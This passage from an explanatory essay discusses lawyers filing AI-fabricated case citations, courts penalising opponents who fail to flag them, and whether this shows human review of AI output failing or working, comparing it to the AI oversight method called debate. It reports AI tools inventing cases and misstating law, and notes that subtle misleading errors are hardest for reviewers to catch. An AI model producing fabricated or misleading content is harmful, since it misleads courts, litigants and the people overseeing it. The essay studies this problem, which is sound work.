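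Opposing lawyers still miss many errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges, while preparing for oral argument, found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresented ones. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the errors.

Courts have begun to penalize lawyers who fail to report an opponent's fabricated citations. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Although the appeal was frivolous, the court refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not reported the fakes. In Minneapolis, a judge wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court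 Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, see a similar duty emerging from a Seventh Circuit decision of March 2026.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". He also said lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citations only if something seemed off.

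Some litigants have no lawyer and, as Liu and colleagues point out, often don't know that AI can invent cases. If the opposing lawyer files a false citation, these litigants are unlikely to catch it, so the clerk and judge have to.

### Is this a failure of review or a success?

On a pessimistic reading, human review fails even when conditions are good. The lawyers had access to the sources, professional training and careers at stake, yet they approved citations that a search would have exposed as false. Some did so again after a warning. A company that asks raters to judge hundreds of AI answers a day would need a reason to expect them to be more careful than these lawyers.

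On the optimistic reading, the cases are public because opponents and judges found the errors. The American legal system didn't need a new way of supervising AI to do this, because it already gave the opposing side a copy of every brief and a motive to attack it, and it published the results. AI researchers have proposed a similar arrangement called debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such methods don't test them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that lawyers and judges also find hardest to catch.

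Both readings describe only what can happen. We can't tell from the record how often it happens, because the record omits errors that lawyers quietly fixed and errors that every reader missed.

In the California Court of Appeal case *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a protective order against her son's father. The father's lawyer filed a brief that cited a nonexistent case and wrongly said the statute required a fear of imminent serious injury, which is only one of four ways to prove abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly reported both errors to the trial judge. The appeals court did not say in its opinion whether AI was involved.

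The judge denied the order anyway and copied the false passages from the father's brief almost word for word, including a missing space. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a new judge, but by then 17 months had passed.
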